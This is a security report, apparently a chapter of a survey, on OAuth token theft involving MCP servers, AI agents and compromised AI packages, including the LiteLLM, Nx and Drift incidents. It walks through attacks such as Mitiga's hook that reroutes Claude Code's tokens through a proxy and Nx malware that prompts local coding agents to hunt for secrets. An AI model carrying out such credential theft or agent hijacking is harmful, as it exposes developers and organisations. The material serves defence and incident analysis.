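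A safeguard called an audience check should make the agent's own token of little use to the company. When the agent signs in, it names the server it wants a token for, and the authorization server records that name as the token's audience. A server must reject any token whose audience is a different server, so the agent's token would work only on the company's own server, which the company already controls.

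The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires agents to name the server a token is for, and requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them (*Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). Some authorization servers don't support this, and an MCP server that relies on one needs another way to find out whom a token was meant for.

A badly built server may skip the check, accept a token meant for the tracker and forward it to the tracker unchanged. This is called token passthrough, and it saves the server's author from writing a second sign-in. The protocol forbids it, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why. The tracker's logs may show the server's requests as coming from someone else, which makes a theft harder to investigate. A thief who stole a tracker token elsewhere can send requests through the server. Passthrough can also bypass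 limits a service places on particular clients.

With a separate upstream token, the company can still reach the tracker, but the tracker has a record of which program received the token. The developer can then cancel the company's access without signing the agent out of anything else.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow the current rules. The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, didn't require authentication. OAuth with PKCE became mandatory for remote sign-ins in March 2025, and audience checks became mandatory in June 2025. The revisions of November 2025 and July 2026 changed how agents identify themselves. A server written in April 2025 could therefore have met every rule of its time without checking whether the tokens it received were issued for it.

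### Tests of 119 sign-ins

The study by Zhou and colleagues, from May 2026, is the most detailed test of how well live servers protect the sign-in. About 40% of the servers required no authentication. An agent has no token to lose at these servers, but anyone can use the server's own access. In a random sample of them, most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let any visitor query more than 5,000 customer records.

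To test an OAuth sign-in, the researchers needed the server to accept a new client program automatically. Developers traditionally register each client with a service by hand, which is impractical when any agent might connect to any server. Many MCP servers therefore offer dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and its redirect addresses, where the browser may go after the sign-in, and the server replies with a client ID.

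Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised this feature. The researchers excluded 387 duplicates, 316 servers behind company access controls and several hundred that didn't work or didn't need a sign-in, which left 119. They connected to these with GitHub Copilot in VS Code, using their own accounts. Their software recorded the sign-in, then sent altered requests to test whether the server rejected them. After checking the results by hand, they reported 325 flaws, with at least one on every server.

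| What the server failed to do | Servers |
|---|---|
| Restrict which redirect addresses a new client can register | 114 |
| Insist on PKCE in its secure form | 81 |
| Show the user where the browser will go after approval | 72 |
| Compare the redirect address in a request properly with the registered one | 28 |
| Reject client IDs that nobody had registered | 12 |
| Use PKCE in the upstream sign-in as well | 12 |
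| Protect a return address carried through the upstream sign-in | 7 |
| Reject an authorization code that someone had already used | 6 |
| Tie the browser's return to the original request with an unpredictable value | 3 |

The rows add up to 335, ten more than the reported total, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off.

The most common flaw results largely from open registration. A cloud-based agent has a redirect address on the public internet, just as an attacker does, so a server meant to accept unfamiliar agents can't refuse all such addresses. Zhou and colleagues recommend a list of permitted addresses, but this would also shut out new agents until someone adds them. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could take tokens from all of them at will.

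### From a link to a stolen code

One of the vulnerable servers gives coding agents access to an application's error reports. An attacker registers a client with this server, with a page on the attacker's own website as the redirect address, and the server issues a valid client ID. The attacker then puts the ID and the redirect address into a sign-in link and persuades a user to open it, perhaps with a message about an expired connection.

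The link leads to the genuine sign-in page. If the user approves the request, the server sends the browser to the attacker's website with an authorization code. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and can use the server as that user. The researchers tested the full attack only in a controlled environment, not on real users.

Checking the redirect address wouldn't stop this, because the address matches the one the attacker registered. PKCE wouldn't stop it either, because it protects a sign-in that an honest agent starts, and here the attacker started the sign-in and knows the random string. The user's last chance to notice is on the consent page, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the redirect address there.

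Sometimes the user doesn't see a consent page. Model Context Protocol describes how this can happen when an intermediate server uses one client ID at the tracker for all its users. Once the developer has approved that ID, the tracker may leave a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page next time. An attacker registers with the intermediate server and sends the developer a link. When the developer opens it, the tracker finds the cookie and approves the request without showing the consent page. The intermediate server then sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address.

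The developer has only clicked a link. The attacker can now use the tracker through the intermediate server, which applies the upstream token to the attacker's requests but doesn't give the attacker the token. To prevent this, the intermediate server has to show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the tracker.

Seven servers had a related weakness. While the user signed in to the upstream service, the server kept the final redirect address in a value that passed through the browser, and it didn't check whether anyone had changed it. An attacker could edit the address in a link and have the authorization code sent elsewhere. One of these servers manages database projects, which includes running queries and changing a database's structure.

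In another case, a server for editing documents accepted a false redirect address and didn't require PKCE. Strictly comparing redirect addresses would have stopped the attack. Zhou and colleagues say the missing PKCE helped make the theft possible, but requiring it probably wouldn't have been enough, because whoever writes the link can include a hash of a string they chose themselves.

The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic client registration. Instead, an agent's client ID is the address of a document on its maker's website that lists the permitted redirect addresses. Attackers can't add an address to another company's document, but they can still publish a document of their own, so the consent page has to show clearly where the browser will go. The new method also can't prevent a malicious program on the user's computer from posing as an agent that receives its codes on that computer.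 According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the old registration method still works and will disappear only in a later version.

### How typical the 119 servers are

The researchers chose servers that allow automatic registration, so the rate of registration flaws can't apply to the other 1,310 OAuth servers, which don't advertise that feature. Companies that put their servers behind access controls may also take more care with the sign-in, so the other flaws may be rarer on those servers.

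In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested another group of live servers in July 2026. Of 414 servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger survey by Zhou and colleagues. The populations differ, as Padilla also collected servers from code-sharing sites and MCP directories, where hobby projects are common. Tests that call a server's tools are also easier to run on servers without a login.

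Of 464 servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. A survey of live servers can therefore become outdated within days, and some of the servers without OAuth were probably experiments that nobody used with a real account.

### When the server is hostile

Zhou and colleagues assumed the servers' operators were honest, so their results don't cover an operator who sets out to steal tokens. Such an operator might want tokens for other services as well as those the agent sends to the operator's server.

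One method is the mix-up attack. The agent starts to sign in to the attacker's server, which redirects the browser to an honest authorization server that the agent also uses. The user approves, and the honest server issues a code. The agent treats the code as if the attacker's server had issued it, so when it tries to exchange the code for a token, it sends the attacker both the code and the secret PKCE string.

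The July 2026 revision addresses this gap by having the authorization server identify itself when it returns a code. The agent must check that identity before it sends the code anywhere. But the revision recommends, and does not require, that authorization servers include the identity, so the agent may have nothing to check when it deals with an older server.

Mistakes in the software that agents are built on can create similar weaknesses. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported that a malicious server could redirect the sign-in of agents that used the protocol's official Python library. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw. The library had been downloaded more than a billion times by July, but that number includes repeated and automated downloads and doesn't show how many agents were vulnerable.

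A hostile server can also try to steal credentials unrelated to the sign-in. During the sign-in, the server tells the agent which web addresses to contact, and it can name an internal address from which cloud machines fetch their own credentials. If the agent runs on such a machine and contacts that address, it retrieves the credentials and may return them to the server in an error message. The risk is mainly to agents hosted in the cloud, since a developer's laptop has no such address. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents refuse addresses inside private networks.

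Padilla found signs of the reverse problem, in which an outsider makes a legitimate server contact that internal address. In one case, the delay was 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried to reach the address but doesn't show that it returned any credentials.

### A proxy between Claude Code and Atlassian

An attacker can also put a hostile server in the path of a connection that the user has already approved. In *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026), the security company Mitiga demonstrated this with Claude Code and the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira. The attack begins when a developer installs a malicious npm package.

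The package's installation script edited Claude Code's settings file. It marked as trusted the folders where developers usually keep their projects, so Claude Code wouldn't ask for confirmation when it opened a project there. Claude Code then ran a hook, a command that starts automatically with each session. The hook replaced the address of Atlassian's server in the settings with the address of the researchers' proxy, a program that relays traffic.

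Claude Code sent its requests, including the access token, to the proxy, which forwarded them to Atlassian. The connection kept working, so the developer had no reason to suspect anything. None of this needed administrator rights. An audience check wouldn't have helped, because the proxy passed the token to the server it was meant for.

Mitiga writes that Claude Code keeps these tokens in the same settings file, but SecretSpec found them in a separate one. The attack works in either case because Claude Code itself retrieves the tokens and sends them to the proxy. Even storing them in the Mac's Keychain would not prevent the theft.

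Replacing the token didn't end the exposure, because the hook stayed in place. When the developer signed in again or Claude Code renewed its access, the new token also went through the proxy. If the developer corrected the server's address, the hook changed it back at the start of the next session. A victim therefore has to remove the hook and repair the settings before replacing the token. Underhill (2026), in *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft*, advises companies to rehearse the clean-up to check that it removes the cause as well as the stolen token.

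Atlassian's logs gave little sign of the theft. The researchers had Claude Code use the stolen token to look up Jira tickets, and the logs showed a real user's account and a familiar source, an IP address that belongs to Anthropic.

Mitiga reported the attack to Anthropic on 10 April 2026. Two days later, Anthropic ruled it out of scope because it depends on the user's initial consent. The researchers partly agree, since an attacker who can run code on a computer can already do a great deal. But they argue that a typical malicious package steals only what it finds during installation, while this one keeps collecting tokens after the victim replaces them.

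The persistence is less distinctive than that comparison suggests, because malware with the developer's permissions can often start at every login and read a token file each time. The demonstration adds a way to persist through the agent's own settings, which security software may not watch, and to get tokens that a credential store would otherwise protect. Each stolen token works only for the service that issued it, although SecurityWeek likens it to a master key for every tool connected to Claude Code. To collect all the tokens, the attacker would have to redirect every server in the settings.

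### Open LiteLLM gateways

Some companies put a gateway between their agents and the services those agents use. LiteLLM, the gateway that the Trivy campaign later reached, passes requests to language models and MCP servers and stores the keys for them, so an intruder could use many connections at once. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, either accepted the default master key or required no login.

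Either condition gave a visitor administrator access. Administrators can add custom checks written in Python to LiteLLM, and a flaw let an attacker use this feature to run any code on the gateway with full rights. The attacker could then read the gateway's keys and try to get into the rest of the company's cloud account. The scan counted open gateways, but it doesn't show how many held valuable keys. Some were probably test installations, like most of the open MCP servers in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

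A second flaw came from token passthrough. Besides its own keys, LiteLLM accepted OAuth tokens for services such as GitHub or Atlassian, which it would forward to that service's MCP server. When a token wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway treated it as one of these OAuth tokens and let the request in. It didn't check whether the token was real, so it accepted requests with a single letter as the token.

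The intruder could then use the tools of any MCP server the company had opened to all gateway users. If one of those tools could search a database or read private code, so could the intruder, without seeing the credential the tool used. Shriki reports that hundreds of gateways were vulnerable and that attackers exploited the flaw on decoy systems set up by Wiz. The US government's cybersecurity agency also lists the flaw as one attackers have used. These reports confirm that attacks happened, but not what the attackers obtained from companies.

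LiteLLM's developers have fixed both flaws. They kept a feature that lets administrators forward requests to any address, including the internal address that supplies cloud credentials, because they don't consider it a vulnerability. Any visitor can use this feature on a gateway that still accepts the default key.

### Malicious MCP servers

Most of the malicious MCP servers that researchers have identified so far were packages that users installed on their own machines. A remote server that misuses tokens would be harder to find, because researchers can inspect an installed package but can't see what a remote operator does with users' tokens.

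The first known case, in September 2025, took emails instead of tokens. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark. Its developer had copied the code of Postmark's official server and published it on npm under the same name. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. The next version, 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

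Those emails could include password resets and other secrets. The server also needed a Postmark credential to send them, so it could have taken that too, but Koi reports only the copied emails. From the package's roughly 1,500 downloads a week, Koi guesses that about 300 organisations were affected and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were copied a day, but it assumed both the share of downloads in use and the number of emails each organisation sent. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove copies that people had already installed.

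Other malicious servers installed ordinary malware on users' computers, as some of the malicious agent skills did. In early 2026, Straiker described a doctored copy of an MCP server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. Users could find it through a GitHub search or an MCP directory, and it eventually installed the infostealer StealC. Any OAuth tokens StealC took would come from the computer's files and browsers, not from an agent's requests to the server.

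*SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses npm packages whose names resemble those of popular packages, such as Claude Code. The malicious packages stole credentials and added a malicious MCP server to coding assistants such as Cursor. The victims had never chosen to install an MCP server.

The package polymarket-mcp-v2 stole cryptocurrency keys, the secrets in `.env` files and other credential files as soon as someone installed it, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-10481*. The package also gave the attacker permanent remote access to the computer. The stolen files could have contained OAuth tokens, although the entry doesn't mention them.

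The malicious code closest to an agent's sign-in was in another package, @kolbo/mcp. OSV's *MAL-2026-13938* (2026) reports that one of the package's files contained a genuine OAuth sign-in with PKCE, followed by malicious code that ran whenever a program loaded the file. That code contacted public services for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where attackers sometimes store instructions for their malware. It ran in the same program as the sign-in, so it could have read the tokens, but that doesn't prove it did.

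## Incident reports: compromised packages that collect tokens

A hostile package such as polymarket-mcp-v2 harms only the people who choose to install it. Attackers can reach many more people by adding malicious code to a package that developers already use. In 2025 and 2026 they did this several times, mostly with packages that people use to build AI agents.

The attacker first needs a way to publish a new version of the package. Most Python packages come from the registry PyPI, and most JavaScript packages come from npm. Both accept uploads from anyone who has a maintainer's publishing token, which often stays valid for a long time. They can also accept releases directly from a project's build system, as npm did with TanStack, so an attacker who controls the build system doesn't need a publishing token.

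Many projects are set to install the latest version of a package, or any version above a minimum, so their next build installs the malicious version automatically. Developers can avoid this by pinning packages, which means specifying the exact version of each one. People may also install a package they have never heard of, because another package depends on it.

The malicious code then has to run. An npm package can include a script that runs during installation, like the one in Mitiga's demonstration. A Python package can add a `.pth` file to the folder where Python keeps its packages. Python reads these files every time it starts and can run code from them, so any Python program on the machine will start the malicious code, even one that never uses the package.

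This code can copy the same files and environment variables as an infostealer and, on a build machine, may also read secrets from memory. It usually sends everything to the attacker at once, and removing the package later doesn't cancel the stolen credentials.

### How a published key led to a poisoned LiteLLM release

LiteLLM, the gateway whose exposed installations Wiz counted, is also a Python package that programs use to call models from many companies. Its developers ran an experimental system called LiteLLM Agent Platform, in which cloud agents wrote code and submitted it to GitHub as pull requests. The company gave the agents an OAuth token from GitHub's command-line tool so they could submit the pull requests.

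*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed. The token came from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so anyone who held it had full control of all the company's repositories.

On 27 May 2026, someone at the company uploaded a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the agent platform. Staff soon noticed the mistake, overwrote the upload and made a note to revoke the exposed keys, but they never revoked the master key.

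On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's OAuth token. GitHub normally requires an owner to give a second factor again before a sensitive change, but not when the request comes with a command-line token, because the owner already gave the second factor when signing in to the tool.

The intruder then used the token to run jobs on the company's build system. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026), the jobs ran on temporary branches of two repositories at about 22:11 UTC the same day. They sent the build system's secrets to an outside address, including the GitHub OAuth tokens of two engineers and credentials for several other internal systems. The intruder deleted the records of both runs minutes later. The security company Socket also found traces of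 these jobs, which Zanki (2026) made public on 23 October in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*.

To publish a malicious version, the intruder wanted LiteLLM's release system to take code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. They first proposed this change through normal review but couldn't get it approved. On the morning of 21 October, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change themselves. They then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

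Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, followed seven minutes later. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the version at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after its release. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

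During the investigation, the company believed the intruder had found the owner's token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, repeats this explanation. Wang's account replaced it later the same day, so the incident is not an example of a token leaking through a log.

### Where the attack could have been stopped

If the company had revoked the master key in May, the intruder couldn't have used it in October. Overwriting the upload wasn't enough, because anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. GitHub can also keep an overwritten version available to people who know its identifier.

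A narrower token would have limited the damage even after the intruder entered the platform. The agents only needed to submit pull requests, and GitHub offers app credentials that cover selected repositories and expire after an hour. The intruder could probably have kept obtaining new credentials while they had access to the platform. But GitHub requires a separate permission to change the files that define build jobs, and without it the intruder couldn't have added the jobs that stole the engineers' tokens.

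Those engineers' tokens didn't have to be in the build system either. The temporary token that GitHub creates for each job is enough for most tasks. Without the engineers' tokens, the intruder could have acted on GitHub only as the owner, and couldn't have made it look as if one engineer had started the release and another had approved it.

Separate approval might have stopped the release. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a device in the company's office approves it. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could now release a version together. The two engineers' tokens wouldn't have been enough under the old rule.

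Wang concedes that the intruder could have used the owner's token to remove the old rule too. The company thinks the intruder used the engineers' tokens mainly to attract less attention in its audit logs. The review process had already rejected the change to the release system once, and the intruder used the owner's token to override that rejection. An approval step therefore protects against a stolen owner token only if the owner can't switch it off, for example because the package registry enforces it.

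The company also had 11 days to notice the intruder between the first theft and the release. A list of its GitHub credentials might have drawn attention to the owner's token beforehand. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*, describes a feature from September 2026 that lets customers of GitHub's enterprise service export such a list, including OAuth tokens. The list helps them find tokens that are unused or have broad permissions, but someone still has to revoke them. It wouldn't have included the master key, which belonged to LiteLLM's own platform.

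### What the October release collected

According to *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), one part of the malicious version collected credentials and the other opened a backdoor through which the attacker could return. Both ran every time Python started. The Korean post advises victims to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version, presumably because a normal reinstallation could leave some behind.

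KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists what the code looked for, including SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud credentials, passwords saved in the browser, environment variables and build secrets. If the machine ran a LiteLLM gateway, the code also took the keys for model providers from the gateway's database. On a cloud machine, it requested the machine's own credentials from the provider's internal address.

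The list also includes tokens from AI developer tools. These could be OAuth tokens, because Claude Code and Codex can save their sign-ins in plain text files. Nobody has published a count of them.

Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000 (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals do this to run models at someone else's expense. The attempts show that the malicious version stole working credentials from at least some users, but by 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

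The best-documented OAuth token thefts in this incident were from LiteLLM itself. The intruder took three GitHub OAuth tokens, one of which agents had been using to submit pull requests. No similar case has been confirmed among the thefts from process memory. However, the owner's token came from the agent platform, and the intruder had it before the malicious package existed.

### The March releases

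LiteLLM had already lost control of its package seven months earlier. LiteLLM traces that incident to the compromised version of Trivy, which ran on the company's build system. TeamPCP, the group that had taken over Trivy's releases, apparently stole a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI from that system.

Integrity360 reports that the group used this token to publish version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The group uploaded both directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release system. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

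Version 1.82.8 was more dangerous than 1.82.7. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the gateway part of the package and ran only when a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, so installing the package was enough. The file started so many copies of itself that it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, which led its researchers to the malicious code. Presumably each copy started Python, which read the file and started another copy.

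According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group then tried to slow the response by using a compromised GitHub account to close the public warning about the attack. It also made 70 of the company's private repositories public, which would have exposed any credentials written into their code. Australian police have since charged two men they suspect of belonging to the group.

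Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* lists environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, build secrets and cryptocurrency wallets among the things the code collected. Most of these aren't OAuth tokens. The code would have collected any OAuth token stored in an environment variable or a settings file, but the published figures don't count these tokens separately.

Penligent reports that LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March, in which PyPI accepts a release from the project's own build system without a stored token. This would have blocked the method TeamPCP used in March. In October, the intruder took over the build system instead, so PyPI accepted the release.

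LiteLLM had also begun to sign its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. In October, the company's own system signed the malicious release, so it would have passed this check. LiteLLM (2026) reports that since November it has signed releases without a stored key. This leaves no signing key to steal, but an intruder who controls the release system could presumably still get a signature.

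Users of the official Docker images were safe in March because those images used pinned packages. In October, the intruder also published malicious Docker images under labels such as `latest`. People who had pinned an older version were safe both times.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python package for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) puts the first at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08. Both were gone from PyPI by 21:30.

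It isn't clear how the attacker got permission to publish. The project's GitHub repository contains no matching release, and the malicious version lacked some files that normally accompany one. Read therefore suspects that the attacker uploaded it directly to PyPI, which would resemble the March attack on LiteLLM more than the October one. Earlier in 2026, an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to publish a malicious version of another Microsoft package, but Wiz has found no link between the two incidents. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that, as of 22 November, Microsoft had still not explained the releases.

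The malicious code used a `.pth` file and was disguised as a diagnostic tool. It searched its own environment variables and those of up to 300 other processes, and copied up to 60 credential files. These included files from the Azure command-line tool's folder, which on Linux normally contains a developer's refresh tokens in plain text.

The code also requested new tokens. On an Azure machine, it requested tokens for 12 Azure services, including storage, a store for secrets, and AI services, from the internal address that supplies cloud credentials. It received OAuth access tokens, which Azure issues to the machine without a user approving them on a consent page. On GitHub Actions, the second version requested identity tokens that the attacker could exchange for access to Azure if the company had set Azure to trust that job.

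Removing stored secrets from a machine doesn't protect it against such requests, but a company can reduce the damage by giving each machine and build job access only to the services it needs.

### Nx and Shai-Hulud

In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool developers use to build software. These versions checked the developer's machine for command-line AI agents and prompted any they found to search for secrets. Ganesan reports that the attack took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines.

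An ordinary infostealer checks a list of known places and misses a password saved in a file called `notes-old.txt`. A coding agent can search for anything that looks like a credential, and it already has the developer's permission to read files. The attackers didn't need prompt injection, because the malware started the agent and gave it instructions as its user would.

The model may still refuse such a request. The figure of 2,349 covers credentials of all types, not just OAuth tokens, and doesn't show how many of them the AI tools found. The attackers used agents to search for credentials, and they stole developers' credentials whether or not an agent had ever used them.

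Shai-Hulud, a worm that began to spread later in 2025, stole npm and GitHub tokens from developers' machines and used them to publish copies of itself in the packages those developers maintained. Attackers therefore didn't have to take over each package separately. Ganesan blames long-lived publishing tokens that work from any machine. In May 2026, a related attack called "Mini Shai-Hulud" put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, according to LiteLLM. npm publishing tokens aren't OAuth tokens, but some of the stolen GitHub tokens may have been.

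### Downloads, possible exposure and confirmed theft

The published figures for these attacks measure different things. A download count can overstate how many machines ran the malicious code, because it includes build systems that install the same package many times a day and security companies that download every new version to inspect it. It can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines. Many machines that ran the code will have held nothing of value.

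| Attack | Downloads | Possible exposure | Confirmed theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, 2025 | Not known | Not known | 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 46,996 | More than 2,500 organisations | Some users' credentials, number unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 | Any machine that ran version 1.107.0 | Three GitHub OAuth tokens and other credentials from LiteLLM itself; some users' cloud credentials, number unknown |
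| agent-framework, November 2026 | Probably a few hundred | Any machine that ran either version | At most 50 transmissions |

CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool that runs* gives the March download count, which covers 46 minutes. Okta had earlier estimated hundreds of thousands of downloads, based on LiteLLM's 96 million in the month before. At that rate, LiteLLM would get about 100,000 downloads in 46 minutes, or about 700,000 between the first malicious release and 16:00 UTC, when PyPI deleted both versions. Okta's estimate fits the longer period, but the quarantine blocked installs for most of that time.

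LiteLLM nevertheless tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their machine. The sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. The security company Sonatype says it was at least two hours. If Sonatype is right, there were more than 46,996 downloads.

The count also leaves out how people came to install LiteLLM. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 other packages on PyPI depended on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Some victims may therefore have installed an MCP server or a library for building agents without knowing it contained LiteLLM.

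The figure of 2,500 organisations first appeared in August. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that the March releases "may have exposed" credentials from that many organisations and from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Both figures come from a report by the security company CloudSEK. Corgea (2026) notes that CloudSEK reconstructed who could have been exposed and didn't confirm that attackers used every credential.

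The figures may include more than the LiteLLM compromise. Hundreds of thousands of pipelines is several times the number of recorded downloads, so if all of them installed the malicious versions, most must have used copies that the download count missed. SOCRadar's simpler explanation is that many of the organisations had probably lost their credentials earlier, through Trivy.

Attackers used some of the credentials stolen in March. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that Wiz saw them test stolen secrets within as little as 24 hours and then explore the accounts, including on Amazon's cloud and GitHub. TeamPCP claims to have taken more than 300 GB of data but, according to Okta, gave no evidence.

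The agent-framework attack was much smaller. The malicious versions were available for 55 minutes, during which the package would get about 220 downloads at its usual rate of 41,000 a week. The malicious code sent stolen data to a free address on a public website, which requires no account but stores a limited number of messages. Wiz confirmed that the site captured at most 50. The code could send a message each time Python started, so these may have come from fewer than 50 machines, but a single message could contain credentials for many programs.

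These figures don't show how many of the stolen credentials still work. G DATA (2026) warns that thieves may wait before using them, and the companies affected in the March case became known only five months later. By then the OAuth access tokens would normally have expired, but any API keys that nobody had replaced could still have worked.

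## Incident reports: break-ins at services that hold tokens for many customers

The intruder who entered LiteLLM's agent platform took a token that belonged to LiteLLM itself, but many AI services hold tokens for hundreds of other organisations. An intruder who reaches those tokens can get into the organisations' accounts without putting malware on their computers or deceiving an agent.

### Why the service keeps the tokens

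Suppose the developer replaces the coding agent on the laptop with a cloud service that sorts new tickets overnight. The service can't get a token from the laptop while it's switched off, and the developer isn't there to sign in again, so the service keeps the refresh token on its own servers and uses it to renew its access whenever it needs to.

These tokens often grant broad access. Arcade (2026), which sells a token service for agents, explains that makers of general-purpose agents don't know in advance what users will ask for, so they request permission for everything the agent might need, such as reading files, sending email and managing a calendar. A program that only synchronises calendars would request far fewer permissions.

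A vendor usually runs the service for all its customers in one cloud environment. Encrypting the tokens helps if a thief copies only the database, but the service has to decrypt them when customers aren't present, so an intruder who controls the service can often decrypt them too. The intruder may also find the client secret stored with the refresh tokens, since the service needs both to renew its access.

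Such thefts predate AI agents. Arcade compares them to a 2022 incident involving GitHub OAuth tokens at the hosting company Heroku and the build service Travis CI, and to a 2023 incident at CircleCI, another build service.

### From Salesloft's GitHub account to Drift's tokens

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Companies can connect Drift to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records, and to services such as Slack and Google Workspace.

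Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* publishes the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated the theft. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attacker used Salesloft's GitHub account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated jobs. The attacker also used the company's personal access tokens to look for secrets, and took those stored in environment variables. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services.

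Salesloft didn't explain how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, as CyberScoop pointed out in September. One of the stolen environment variables could have contained a key to the cloud environment, but Mandiant didn't say so in its closing summary. CyberScoop also noted that Salesloft hadn't said why the tokens were in the cloud. Drift probably needed them there to update customers' records.

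The attacker used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker first counted each company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in Salesforce, then exported large amounts of data. The attacker searched this data for more credentials, including passwords, keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data-storage company Snowflake.

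People sometimes paste passwords or keys into support cases, so an attacker whose token opened only Salesforce could find credentials there for a company's cloud accounts. Revoking the token didn't protect any credentials the attacker had already found.

The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but this didn't affect the logs. Drift's requests came from a published list of network addresses, so a successful connection from anywhere else was suspicious. Larsen and colleagues list 20 suspicious addresses, 18 of which belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' location. A customer could have blocked these connections by setting Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's addresses.

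### Cutting off Drift's access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers had to reconnect Drift but didn't have to work out whether an attacker had stolen their token.

At that point, Salesloft believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email in some Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues describe the number of accounts as very small. Each token gave access only to the account connected to Drift, not to the rest of the company's email. Google revoked the tokens, switched off Drift's connection to Workspace and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. The email tokens may therefore have worked a week longer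 than the Salesforce ones.

Salesloft centrally replaced the OAuth client keys it managed for Drift, and Clari/Salesloft reports that this invalidated all the affected tokens. Salesloft couldn't do the same for API keys, so customers who had connected Drift with one had to revoke it themselves at each connected service.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, 16 days after the first token revocation, although Salesloft had written in August that it saw no evidence of ongoing malicious activity. The attacker may have kept some access to Drift's own systems after losing the Salesforce tokens, but the published summary doesn't date the individual steps, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

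Customers also had to consider whether their suppliers used Drift. Workday (2025), which makes personnel and finance software, learned of the problem on 23 August. It disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens, then began checking which of its vendors used Drift, presumably because a vendor's records could contain Workday's information.

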